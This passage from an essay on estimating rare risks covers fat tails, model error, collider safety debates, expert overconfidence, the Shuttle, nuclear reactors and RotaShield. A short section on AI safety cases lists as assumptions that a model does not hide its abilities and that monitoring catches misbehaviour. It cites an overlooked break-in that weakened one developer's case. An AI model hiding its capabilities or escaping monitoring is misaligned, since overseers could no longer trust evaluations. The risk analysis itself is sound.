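Tail exponents are hard to estimate, which is a fair criticism of fat-tail arguments. The standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events in the tail. With 20 events and an estimate of 1.1, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.6, so the mean harm could be anywhere from 2.7 times the smallest harm to infinite. Henderson and colleagues' estimate of 206 years has a standard deviation of 621 years. They also couldn't rule out a lognormal distribution, in which the probability of extreme events falls faster as their size increases. Wheatley and colleagues call the uncertainty in their own forecasts "tremendous".

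This uncertainty is a reason to distrust any single figure for expected harm, but it doesn't justify assuming a thin tail. If the exponent is equally likely to be 1.1 or 2, the mean is 11 times the smallest harm in the first case and 2 times in the second, which averages to 6.5 times. Using the midpoint of the two exponents, 1.55, would give 2.8 times. Because the mean rises more and more steeply as the exponent approaches 1, uncertainty about the exponent usually raises expected harm.

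A ceiling on harm limits the problem. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, gives the example of an insurance company, which can't pay out more than the total value of the buildings it covers. The table shows the mean harm per event when the smallest harm counted is $1 million and no event can exceed the ceiling.

| Exponent | Ceiling of $100 million | Ceiling of $1 billion | No ceiling |
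| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 1.5 | $2.7 million | $2.9 million | $3 million |
| 1.1 | $4.1 million | $5.5 million | $11 million |
| 0.7 | $7.2 million | $16.3 million | Infinite |

An assessor who can justify a ceiling of $100 million can estimate the mean at between $1.5 million and $7.2 million without knowing which of these exponents is right. That range may be narrow enough for a decision. The ceiling matters far more when the exponent is below 1. Wheatley and colleagues estimate the mean yearly cost of nuclear accidents at about $1.5 billion if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, and at $5.5 billion if one could be ten times worse.

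An upper limit on harm is more useful for some systems than for others. A single robotaxi crash can injure only the people in and around a few vehicles, so its limit is low, although a faulty update could cause many crashes on the same day. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, the limit is so high that it hardly narrows the estimate. An assessor can still report how often moderate failures occur with such a model, but shouldn't use the average harm of past incidents to forecast total harm.

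Another worry is that an assessor who applies the fat-tail argument to only one option can justify any precaution, since a large enough imagined disaster outweighs any drawback. But keeping robotaxis off the road may lead to deaths that safer cars would have prevented, and delaying a useful model may do harm as well. An assessor should therefore use the same method for every option. The assessor should also explain how a small failure could grow into a large one, for example by spreading between systems or affecting many copies of a model at once, because the fat tail is only a guess without such a mechanism.

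Where the mechanism is plausible, the least burdensome precautions are often those that limit how bad one failure can become. They don't require knowing the exponent or predicting every kind of failure. Koopman argues that the Cruise car should at least have needed a remote operator's permission before it moved again, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian who was probably hit, and had then lost sight of her. That rule would not have prevented the collision, but it could have prevented the car from dragging her, and it would have meant a short delay after a rare kind of crash.

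## Allowing for the chance that the safety argument is wrong

Every calculation so far has relied on assumptions, such as values for the correlation between prompts, the detection rate or the tail exponent. A confidence interval accounts for bad luck in sampling only if its assumptions hold, and it doesn't account for the chance that they are wrong. The possibility that an estimate's assumptions or reasoning are wrong is called model error.

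The simplest correction is to multiply the confidence level by the probability that the argument's assumptions hold. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 test prompts without a failure, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate at 0.3 percent, but the evaluator sees a 10 percent chance that the prompts don't represent real use. The method gives a bound at or above the true rate at least 95 percent of the time if the prompts are representative, but the bound could be too low every time if they aren't. The evaluator can therefore count on the bound being high enough only about 85 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.95).

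More prompts of the same kind would lower the bound but not the 10 percent chance that the prompts are unrepresentative, so she could never claim more than 90 percent confidence. To claim 95 percent, she has to get that chance below 5 percent. If she gets it down to 3 percent, she needs 97.9 percent confidence in the sampling, which raises the numerator in the rule of three from 3 to 3.9. These figures assume that the bound fails whenever the prompts are unrepresentative, but unrepresentative prompts might be harder than real requests, in which case the bound would still hold.

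### A formula for flawed arguments

When someone claims that a risk is tiny, model error can matter more than the claimed figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the safety argument A. The overall probability of catastrophe is then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Of these numbers, a risk report normally provides only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument were flawed. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

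With the same two guesses, the formula changes other claims as follows:

| Risk claimed by the report | Overall risk |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 999,000 |
| Impossible | 1 in a million |

Suppose the possibility of a flaw in a safety argument adds one in a million to the risk of a catastrophe. This barely changes the total if the argument puts the risk at one in a thousand, but it makes up nearly all of the total if the argument puts the risk at one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened in the second case, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. Ord and colleagues recommend the extra analysis only when the stakes are very high, because an additional one in a million chance of something like a house fire is too small to justify the effort.

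### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by dividing it into its background theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. American weapons designers used a sound theory but a faulty model for the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. They neglected the reactions of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's software required metric ones.

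Several error rates give a rough idea of how common such flaws are:

- Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. A statistical model suggested that this would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.
- About 11 percent of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.
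- Hospital staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 percent of cases, although lives depended on it.

These rates don't measure the chance that a safety argument reaches the wrong conclusion. Retractions miss many serious flaws, while the errors in the two journals were mostly in rounding and copying, which rarely reverse a result. A major safety report also gets more checking than an ordinary paper. One in a thousand is therefore only a guess, but these rates give no reason to think that a long technical argument could be a million times more reliable than that.

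### The particle-collider debate

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared it could produce a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. One group used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the risk was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years.

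In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied this bound by a world population of 6 billion, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The group had also called it "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", a period over which its own upper bound on the risk rises to 100 percent.

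A second group first wrote that a bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it, but Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly based on the original version. Kent stressed that the figures were upper bounds and that the true risk might well be zero. But neither group had said how confident it was in the assumptions behind its bounds, so Kent found it hard to see what the figures meant. A related paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calls even a one in a million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the possible outcome is a global catastrophe.

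Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the exploding-star calculation. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. The possibility of error would then add more risk than the bound unless the chance of disaster given an error was below about 1 in 150,000.

The cosmic-ray argument did have a flaw. After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' view that experts overlook flaws in important safety arguments. It also shows that a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is flawed, so the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk if the argument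 fails.

For the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, they used the formula to work backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

They nevertheless praised CERN's analysis of black holes because it made three arguments. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that argument also failed, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers part of the risk that the previous one is wrong.

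*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote that analysis, once spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That may be fair if the physics is right, but it can't be the overall probability. Even if the analysis had only a one in a trillion chance of being wrong, an overall probability that low would require the probability of disaster in that case to be below 10⁻²⁸.

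### Experts' intervals are too narrow

Physicists publish error bars with their measurements, and later, more precise measurements show how often those error bars were too small. If errors followed a bell curve, only 2 percent of new results would fall more than 2.3 standard errors from the old value. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) compared old and new values of quantities such as the speed of light. According to *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter 1999), between about 10 and 40 percent of the new values were more than 2.3 standard errors from the old ones.

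One of Henrion and Fischhoff's examples is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was off by three standard errors because Millikan used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Repeating the experiment with the same value would have narrowed the error bars around the wrong answer. Agreement between laboratories can also mislead. Six measurements of one property of subatomic particles agreed reasonably well before 1973, but more accurate measurements have since differed from their average by about seven standard errors.

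Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared 340 early measurements in particle and nuclear physics with much more precise later ones. Between 15 and 30 percent of the early values were wrong by more than two stated standard errors, compared with the 5 percent expected. About 5 percent were wrong by more than four, roughly 700 times as many as expected under a bell curve. The full record was worse, because Shlyakhter excluded errors of more than ten standard errors as probable blunders.

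Forecasts did worse than measurements. Shlyakhter checked United Nations population projections for 1985 and American energy projections for 1990, and generously assumed that the range between each forecaster's high and low figures was meant to contain the true value only 68 percent of the time. The curve that best fit the errors still put almost half of them beyond two standard deviations.

Experience didn't necessarily reduce overconfidence. A companion chapter, *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994), followed successive measurements of how long a neutron survives. The errors shrank over the years, but so did the stated uncertainties, so the true value fell outside the error bars about as badly as before.

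The largest study, *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. The table shows the share of pairs that differed by more than two or five combined standard errors.

| Field | More than 2 | More than 5 | Standard errors needed to cover 95% of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bell curve, for comparison | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
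| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

Even among important quantities, the fundamental constants had some of the largest disagreements. Many of the causes were things nobody would have thought to include in an error bar. At CERN, researchers measuring a particle's mass eventually discovered that electric current leaking from a nearby railway was disturbing their accelerator's magnets.

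Some experts do much better. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute to forecasting many similar events and quickly finding out whether they were right. Physicians' estimates of patients' chances of survival are also reasonably good. Experts facing something new tend to do worse. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts gave ranges that they expected to contain the outcome 75 percent of the time, but fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside. Laypeople in the study were even more overconfident.

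Claims of extreme confidence seem to be the least reliable. The blogger Scott Alexander reports that people who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million were wrong about 5 percent of the time. Those people were answering quiz-style questions, and a team writing a safety report will take more care. But someone assessing the risk of an AI catastrophe lacks the practice and feedback that weather forecasters get, so the record of population and energy forecasts is probably a better guide to how reliable the assessment is than the record of weather forecasts.

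### Moves of 25 standard deviations

Sometimes an event is so improbable under a model that it shows the model is wrong. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) recounts how David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, tried to explain in August 2007 why one of the bank's main funds had lost 27 percent of its value since January. He said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". On a bell curve, a single daily loss of that size should occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years. A commentator quoted in the paper joked that either something had happened that should happen once in 100,000 years, or Goldman's models were wrong. The joke greatly understated the models' error, since 100,000 years is far shorter than 10¹³⁵ years.

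Suppose an investor thought that the bell curve had only a one in a billion chance of being the wrong model, and that under a better model a loss of 25 standard deviations would occur once in 10,000 days. By Bayes' rule, the investor should be practically certain after one such loss that the bell curve was wrong.

Taleb applies the same reasoning in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners blamed a "10 sigma" event, a move of ten standard deviations. Taleb compares this to measuring a table with an unreliable ruler, where the result may reveal more about the ruler than about the table. Likewise, if an AI system soon has a failure that its developer had given a one-in-a-billion chance, the developer should doubt the estimate before blaming bad luck. A record with no failures can't expose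 a bad estimate, because an estimate that puts a rare risk far too low predicts the same clean record as an accurate one.

### Ways to widen an interval

Statisticians have several methods of allowing for model error, and each can miss something important.

Model averaging takes several models, weights each by the probability that it is right, and averages their predictions. Suppose an assessor gives 90 percent weight to a model in which a system fails once in a million trials, and 10 percent to one in which it fails once in a thousand. The average failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the pessimistic model. A thousand trials without a failure would lower that model's weight only to about 4 percent, because a system that fails once in a thousand trials would still have a good chance of passing them all. The method leaves out any model that nobody listed. Ord and colleagues'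 formula can be seen as a model average with one extra entry for everything left off the list.

Analysts can widen a stated uncertainty based on the record of earlier mistakes. Physicists often multiply stated errors by the Birge ratio, which compares how widely measurements scatter with how widely their error bars imply they should. For 16 measurements of the strength of gravity, the ratio is 3.6, according to *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant of Gravitation* (2019). The ratio can't detect a mistake that all the measurements share, because such a mistake would shift them together without increasing the scatter.

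Shlyakhter's version replaces the usual 1.96 standard errors with a number based on past performance in similar work. For physical measurements this is 3.8, and for population and energy forecasts Shlyakhter's formula gives about 8.1. Suppose an expert puts a failure rate at 1 in 10,000 and is 95 percent sure that this is right to within a factor of ten. If we apply the correction to the logarithm of the rate, as Shlyakhter did for cancer risks, the upper end changes as follows:

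| Expert's past accuracy resembles | Upper end of the 95 percent range |
| --- | --- |
| An ideal bell curve | 1 in 1,000 |
| Physical measurements | About 1 in 115 |
| Population and energy forecasts | No limit below 100 percent |

The last row shows that an expert no better calibrated than those forecasters has given no useful upper limit. The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, and nobody has a long enough list of AI risk estimates with known outcomes to calculate the right factor. Borrowing a factor from physics or demography is better than making no correction, but the result depends heavily on which one is used.

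A worst-case method finds the highest probability that any distribution in a set of possible distributions allows. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues applied to road testing, does this for prior beliefs. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) sets a maximum probability for large losses across several competing financial models. It begins with a bell curve fitted to 2,013 daily returns on the Dow Jones index of American shares, which have a standard deviation of about 1.2 percent. Under that curve, a one-day fall of more than 15 percent has a probability below 1 in 10³⁵.

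A standard inequality gives the worst case over all distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. By that limit, the probability of such a fall on any given day could be as high as 0.6 percent, which would mean more than one a year, although the index has fallen that far on only one day in its history. The bell curve makes the fall look far too unlikely, but the worst-case limit is too high to be of much use to an investor. An assessor can get a tighter limit by excluding implausible distributions, but each exclusion is an assumption that could be wrong. Even the looser limit assumes that the standard deviation is known, which is doubtful for harms with fat tails.

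### Could a possible flaw block anything?

Critics object that the estimated risk if the safety argument is flawed is arbitrary. Whoever chooses the number can make any activity look unacceptable, because no argument is certain and nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world.

Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works well for the pencil example, and a developer could also use it to contest the number by arguing that nobody has described a plausible route from the flaw to the disaster. It helps less when a route exists but no one can say how likely it is.

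Doubt about a safety argument raises the estimated risk when the claimed risk is very low. If the claim is one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher, so allowing for other values raises the average. By the same logic, doubt lowers an estimate close to 100 percent. This answers another objection, that doubt should make the risk more uncertain without making it higher. That objection does hold for moderate estimates.

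Critics can apply the formula to Ord and colleagues' own argument, which might also be wrong. Ord and colleagues accept this and suppose a 90 percent chance that readers should take reports at face value. The adjusted estimate for a reported risk of one in a billion then falls from one in a million to about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

Kent faced a similar complaint about limits on catastrophic risk. British rules allowed a nuclear waste site at most a one in a million chance per year of seriously harming a handful of people. Applying the same standard to a risk to the whole population would require a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and critics said that applying such limits everywhere would halt progress. Kent answered that the critics should first identify specific activities that would have to stop, and that society could revise a limit that proved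 unworkable. Kent also thought that further theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have lowered the risk bounds for RHIC considerably. The complaint still has some force, because an argument with a realistic chance of error cannot by itself establish that a risk is anywhere near as low as 10⁻¹⁵.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worry about tiny probabilities is irrelevant to AI, where the claimed chances of disaster are "very far from tiny". This persuades only people who already accept those estimates, and critics often don't.

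The objection is right that the formula can't produce a trustworthy figure from invented inputs. The formula is best used as Ord and colleagues used it for CERN. An assessor decides how much risk is acceptable, estimates the chance of a flaw, and calculates how dangerous a flaw would have to be to change the decision. People who disagree about the exact risk may still agree on whether it exceeds that threshold.

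### Applying the formula to an AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and Krook, 2025) tried to quantify confidence in an AI safety case. The case used an "inability argument", which holds that a model isn't capable enough to cause a particular harm, here through cyber misuse. The paper's method, Assurance 2.0, breaks such an argument into smaller claims and searches for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false. Confidence proved difficult to quantify, but trying to do so can improve the safety case. The paper also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

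For the most basic claims, they used a Delphi process, in which panelists give estimates, compare reasons and revise. Their panel consisted entirely of language models, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but a panel can give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement among these models is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts, as it is when several models pass the same safety test.

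An example shows why the order of investigation matters. Suppose a safety case gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe during a model's release. The argument depends on four claims: the tests represent real use, the model didn't hide its abilities, the monitoring works, and users can't add dangerous abilities later. An assessor is 95 percent confident in each claim and treats them as independent, so the probability that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. The assessor estimates that if any claim is false, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000.

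| Change to the safety case | Overall risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 5,200 |
| More testing cuts the risk under a sound argument tenfold | 1 in 5,400 |
| More checking raises confidence in each claim to 99 percent | 1 in 20,400 |

The overall risk starts at about 19 times the stated figure. Ten times as much failure-free testing of the same kind barely changes it, while better support for the four claims cuts it by three-quarters. This comparison holds even if the 1 in 1,000 is several times too high or too low, because the possibility of a flaw would still contribute most of the risk.

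A second argument for the same conclusion can also help, as it did at CERN, but only if the two don't fail together. Two independent arguments that each have a 10 percent chance of failing will both fail 1 percent of the time. If half of each argument's chance of failure comes from a shared flaw, both will fail just over 5 percent of the time. Kent raised this problem about RHIC, where the evidence from cosmic rays relied on some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments.

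Two claims in Anthropic's February 2026 case for Claude Opus 4.6 shared a weakness of this kind, because both depended on Anthropic noticing misbehaviour when it happened. The claim about training methods relied heavily on the absence of warning signs from earlier models, and the claim about tests and monitoring relied on the absence of warning signs from Opus 4.6. The break-in that Anthropic overlooked for about seven months weakened both claims.

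In the formula, the break-ins raised the probability that the argument was unsound, even if they did not change the risk under a sound argument. Anthropic responded sensibly to that kind of doubt when it moved from "very low" to "low" in August. An assessor using the formula in February could have made some allowance for overlooked misbehaviour before anyone found an example, since Anthropic had already named that possibility as a weakness of its case.

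## Comparing the assurance with past ones that failed

To estimate how often safety arguments turn out wrong, an assessor can look at past assurances whose outcomes are now known. The Space Shuttle, American nuclear power and the RotaShield vaccine all began with short safety records, and later experience gave a much better idea of the true risk.

### The Space Shuttle

By January 1986 the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. On the 25th flight, a seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets leaked hot gas, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry's report, says that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA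 could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The 24 flights without a loss gave a 95 percent upper bound of 11.7 percent on the loss rate, or about one loss in 8.5 flights. Showing a rate of 1 in 100,000 by flying alone would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss. The record also did very little to settle the disagreement between the managers and the engineers. A Shuttle with the managers' failure rate would almost certainly complete 24 flights, but one with the engineers' rate would do so 79 percent of the time, so the record was only 1.3 times as likely under the managers' rate. The loss of the next flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' rate.

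The flight records of other rockets were better evidence. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and said special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. Since the Shuttle had two boosters, even 1 in 100 would mean a booster failure about every 50 flights on average. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

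There had also been warnings on several of the 24 flights, when hot gas eroded the boosters' rubber seals or blew past them, which the design did not allow for. Officials pointed out that the erosion on one earlier flight was only a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in a test, and called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the seal to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

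According to the inquiry's main report, seals showed damage on 4 of the 21 flights launched at 61°F (16°C) or warmer, and on all 3 launched in colder weather. Challenger took off at 36°F (2°C), colder than any earlier flight. NASA had no flight record for those conditions, and the damage on the three closest flights was evidence of danger.

Counting damaged seals as failures would therefore have given NASA a record of 7 failures in 24 flights, but not a precise estimate of the chance of disaster. None of the 7 flights with damaged seals ended in a loss, so the upper bound on the chance that damage leads to a loss is 35 percent. Multiplying that by the observed rate of damage gives about 10 percent per flight, close to the bound from the clean record. The damage was useful mainly because it showed engineers which part to investigate and made a rate of 1 in 100,000 very hard to believe.

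NASA had loosened its definition of failure for the main engines too. The aviation regulator treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks kept appearing, NASA moved towards counting only a complete break as one, and Feynman noted that "with this definition no engine has yet failed".

After three decades of Shuttle flights, NASA analysts estimated the risk at each past stage of the programme. An early version of their results, reported by collectSPACE, gave a 1 in 9 chance of disaster on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. At those odds, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) cites a later figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight. People grew more confident with each success,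 but Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

These estimates depend on a model built after both Shuttle losses, so they may exaggerate how dangerous the early flights were. A direct count gives 2 losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The engineers' estimate fits this well. If the managers' rate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

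Better analysis could have helped, but perhaps not enough. Benjamin and colleagues report that in 1982 a consultancy used engineering judgement to put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another analyst relied more on failure data and got about 1 in 35. But Benjamin and colleagues also calculate that even a detailed risk analysis on the eve of the Challenger flight would have underestimated the risk about fivefold. This is because engineers knew that seals and insulating foam could fail, but greatly underestimated how likely this was to destroy a Shuttle, as foam did to Columbia in 2003.

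### Nuclear reactors

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, which estimated how often a reactor's fuel would melt. About 60 people, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, had worked on it over three years. The study called it "significant" that reactors of the type it covered had run for a combined total of some 200 years without a fuel-melting accident.

That record gives an upper bound of one core melt per 67 reactor-years. The study's estimate was one per 20,000, which is 300 times lower. The team reached its estimate by tracing the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could melt a core and calculating the probability of each.

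Multiplying failure probabilities underestimates the risk when the failures share a cause. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes how General Electric calculated in 1966 that the yearly chance of catastrophe was one in a million. The company assumed that three major systems each failed once in a hundred years and multiplied the three probabilities. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

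After a critical review, the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's numerical estimates of overall risk reliable. Then, on 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years, judging by the 200 in the study and the 50 or more plants in operation since. At the study's rate, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2 percent. The study had not taken into account that operators might lack adequate instruments to diagnose a problem, as they did at Three Mile Island.

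The containment building held, however, and the accident did little measurable harm to people nearby. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history of the episode, the study had seemed headed for irrelevance until the accident revived it. Engineers have since used its method widely to find weak points in plants, which doesn't require the overall probability to be right.

Reactors worldwide had accumulated about 15,000 reactor-years by the end of 2012. This record contradicts the 1975 estimate more or less strongly depending on what counts as a core melt and whether the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one event or three. The last column below gives the chance of seeing at least the counted number of core melts if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years.

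| Count | Core melts | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance at the 1975 rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benjamin and colleagues: three major accidents | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| Raju: commercial reactors, Fukushima counted once | 6 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Raju: commercial reactors, Fukushima counted three times | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 700,000 |

Raju prefers the last count, because a rate per reactor-year should include every ruined reactor. That is right for estimating the rate, but the probability in the last row assumes that the three Fukushima reactors failed independently, when the same tsunami caused all three failures. The row with six events is a fairer test of the 1975 estimate. Rose and Sweeting (2016) used other lists of accidents and estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years.

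The study's defenders rightly reply that it covered only the two types of water-cooled reactor then common in the United States, and that Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a different design. Three Mile Island is the only core melt among American commercial plants of these two types in what must now be about 5,000 reactor-years. At the rate the study estimated in 1975, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 22 percent, so this narrower record doesn't refute the estimate. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, compared the study's prediction with experience in American, foreign and naval reactors and concluded that the central estimate could not be more than four times too low. Benjamin and colleagues think the estimate was 4 to 10 times too low for the reactors of its day.

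Another defence is that old accidents are a poor guide to current plants, because the industry changed its designs and procedures after each major accident. Three Mile Island led to full-scale control-room simulators and new emergency instructions, and in response to Fukushima, designers are moving towards reactors that can stay cool for longer without electricity. Some experts even argue that no one can estimate the risk at all, because each accident happens at a plant unlike the last. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers' clients also learn from accidents, yet insurers can still find stable patterns in their losses.

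The evidence for learning is mixed. Wheatley and colleagues found that accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent per plant from the 1970s, fell sharply after Chernobyl in 1986, and then levelled off at 2 or 3 per thousand plants per year. Rose and Sweeting tested whether accidents in general became rarer as the industry gained experience, and found little or no effect, depending on which list of accidents they used. The two studies counted different sets of accidents, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither result shows whether core melts in particular have become rarer, and there have been too few melts to detect a modest improvement.

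Raju tested the claims for newer reactors, whose makers promise fewer than one core melt per million reactor-years. Even allowing safety to improve steadily with experience, Raju put the probability that they were right at about one in 100 billion or less. I don't think the evidence supports that much confidence that the makers are wrong. The calculation allows at most a 50-fold improvement since the first commercial reactors, while the makers claim rates several hundred times lower than the historical average, so it rules out most of the claimed improvement by assumption. But Raju is right that the operating record doesn't support such a low rate and that earlier calculations of the same kind have a poor history.

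Critics' forecasts need checking too. Rose and Sweeting wrote in 2016 that more than one core melt could happen within a decade. At their rate, the world's 420 or so working reactors would average about 1.1 core melts in ten years, with about a one in three chance of none. No further core melt at a power plant has been reported since Fukushima, which is mild evidence in the industry's favour.

### RotaShield and the limits of drug trials

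In August 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. During the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants who received a placebo had intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would fall in the larger vaccinated group 39 percent of the time, so the difference was not statistically significant. Regulators listed the blockage as a possible side effect and asked for monitoring after the launch.

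"Not significant" meant only that chance could explain the difference. If the vaccine had caused all five cases, the 95 percent upper bound on its risk would have been one blockage per 957 infants. The timing of the cases was more suspicious than their number, since three of the five came within a week of a dose.

By early July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases to the national monitoring system, and health officials recommended suspending the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy et al., 2001) compared 429 infants who had the blockage with 1,763 who did not. In the period from 3 to 14 days after the first dose, the risk was about 22 times the normal level. A national programme would cause an estimated one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the vaccine would have caused only one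 or two of the cases in the original trials, too few to distinguish from chance.

Monitoring after RotaShield's release detected the risk far better than its trials could have, because doctors recognised the blockage and had somewhere to report it. Withdrawing the vaccine also had a downside. Rotavirus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries, where a vaccine with this risk could have saved many more lives than it took.

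Regulators have agreed on how many people should test a medicine intended for long-term use against conditions that don't threaten life. The International Council for Harmonisation set out the numbers in 1994 in *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (ICH E1). The last two columns show the results of the formulas for a clean record.

| People who take the drug | Duration | Rate excluded at 95% confidence | Chance of missing a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 |
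| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1,500 | Any, including short use | 1 in 500 | 22% |
| 300 to 600 | Six months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 | 74% to 55% |
| 100 | One year | 3 in 100 | 90% |

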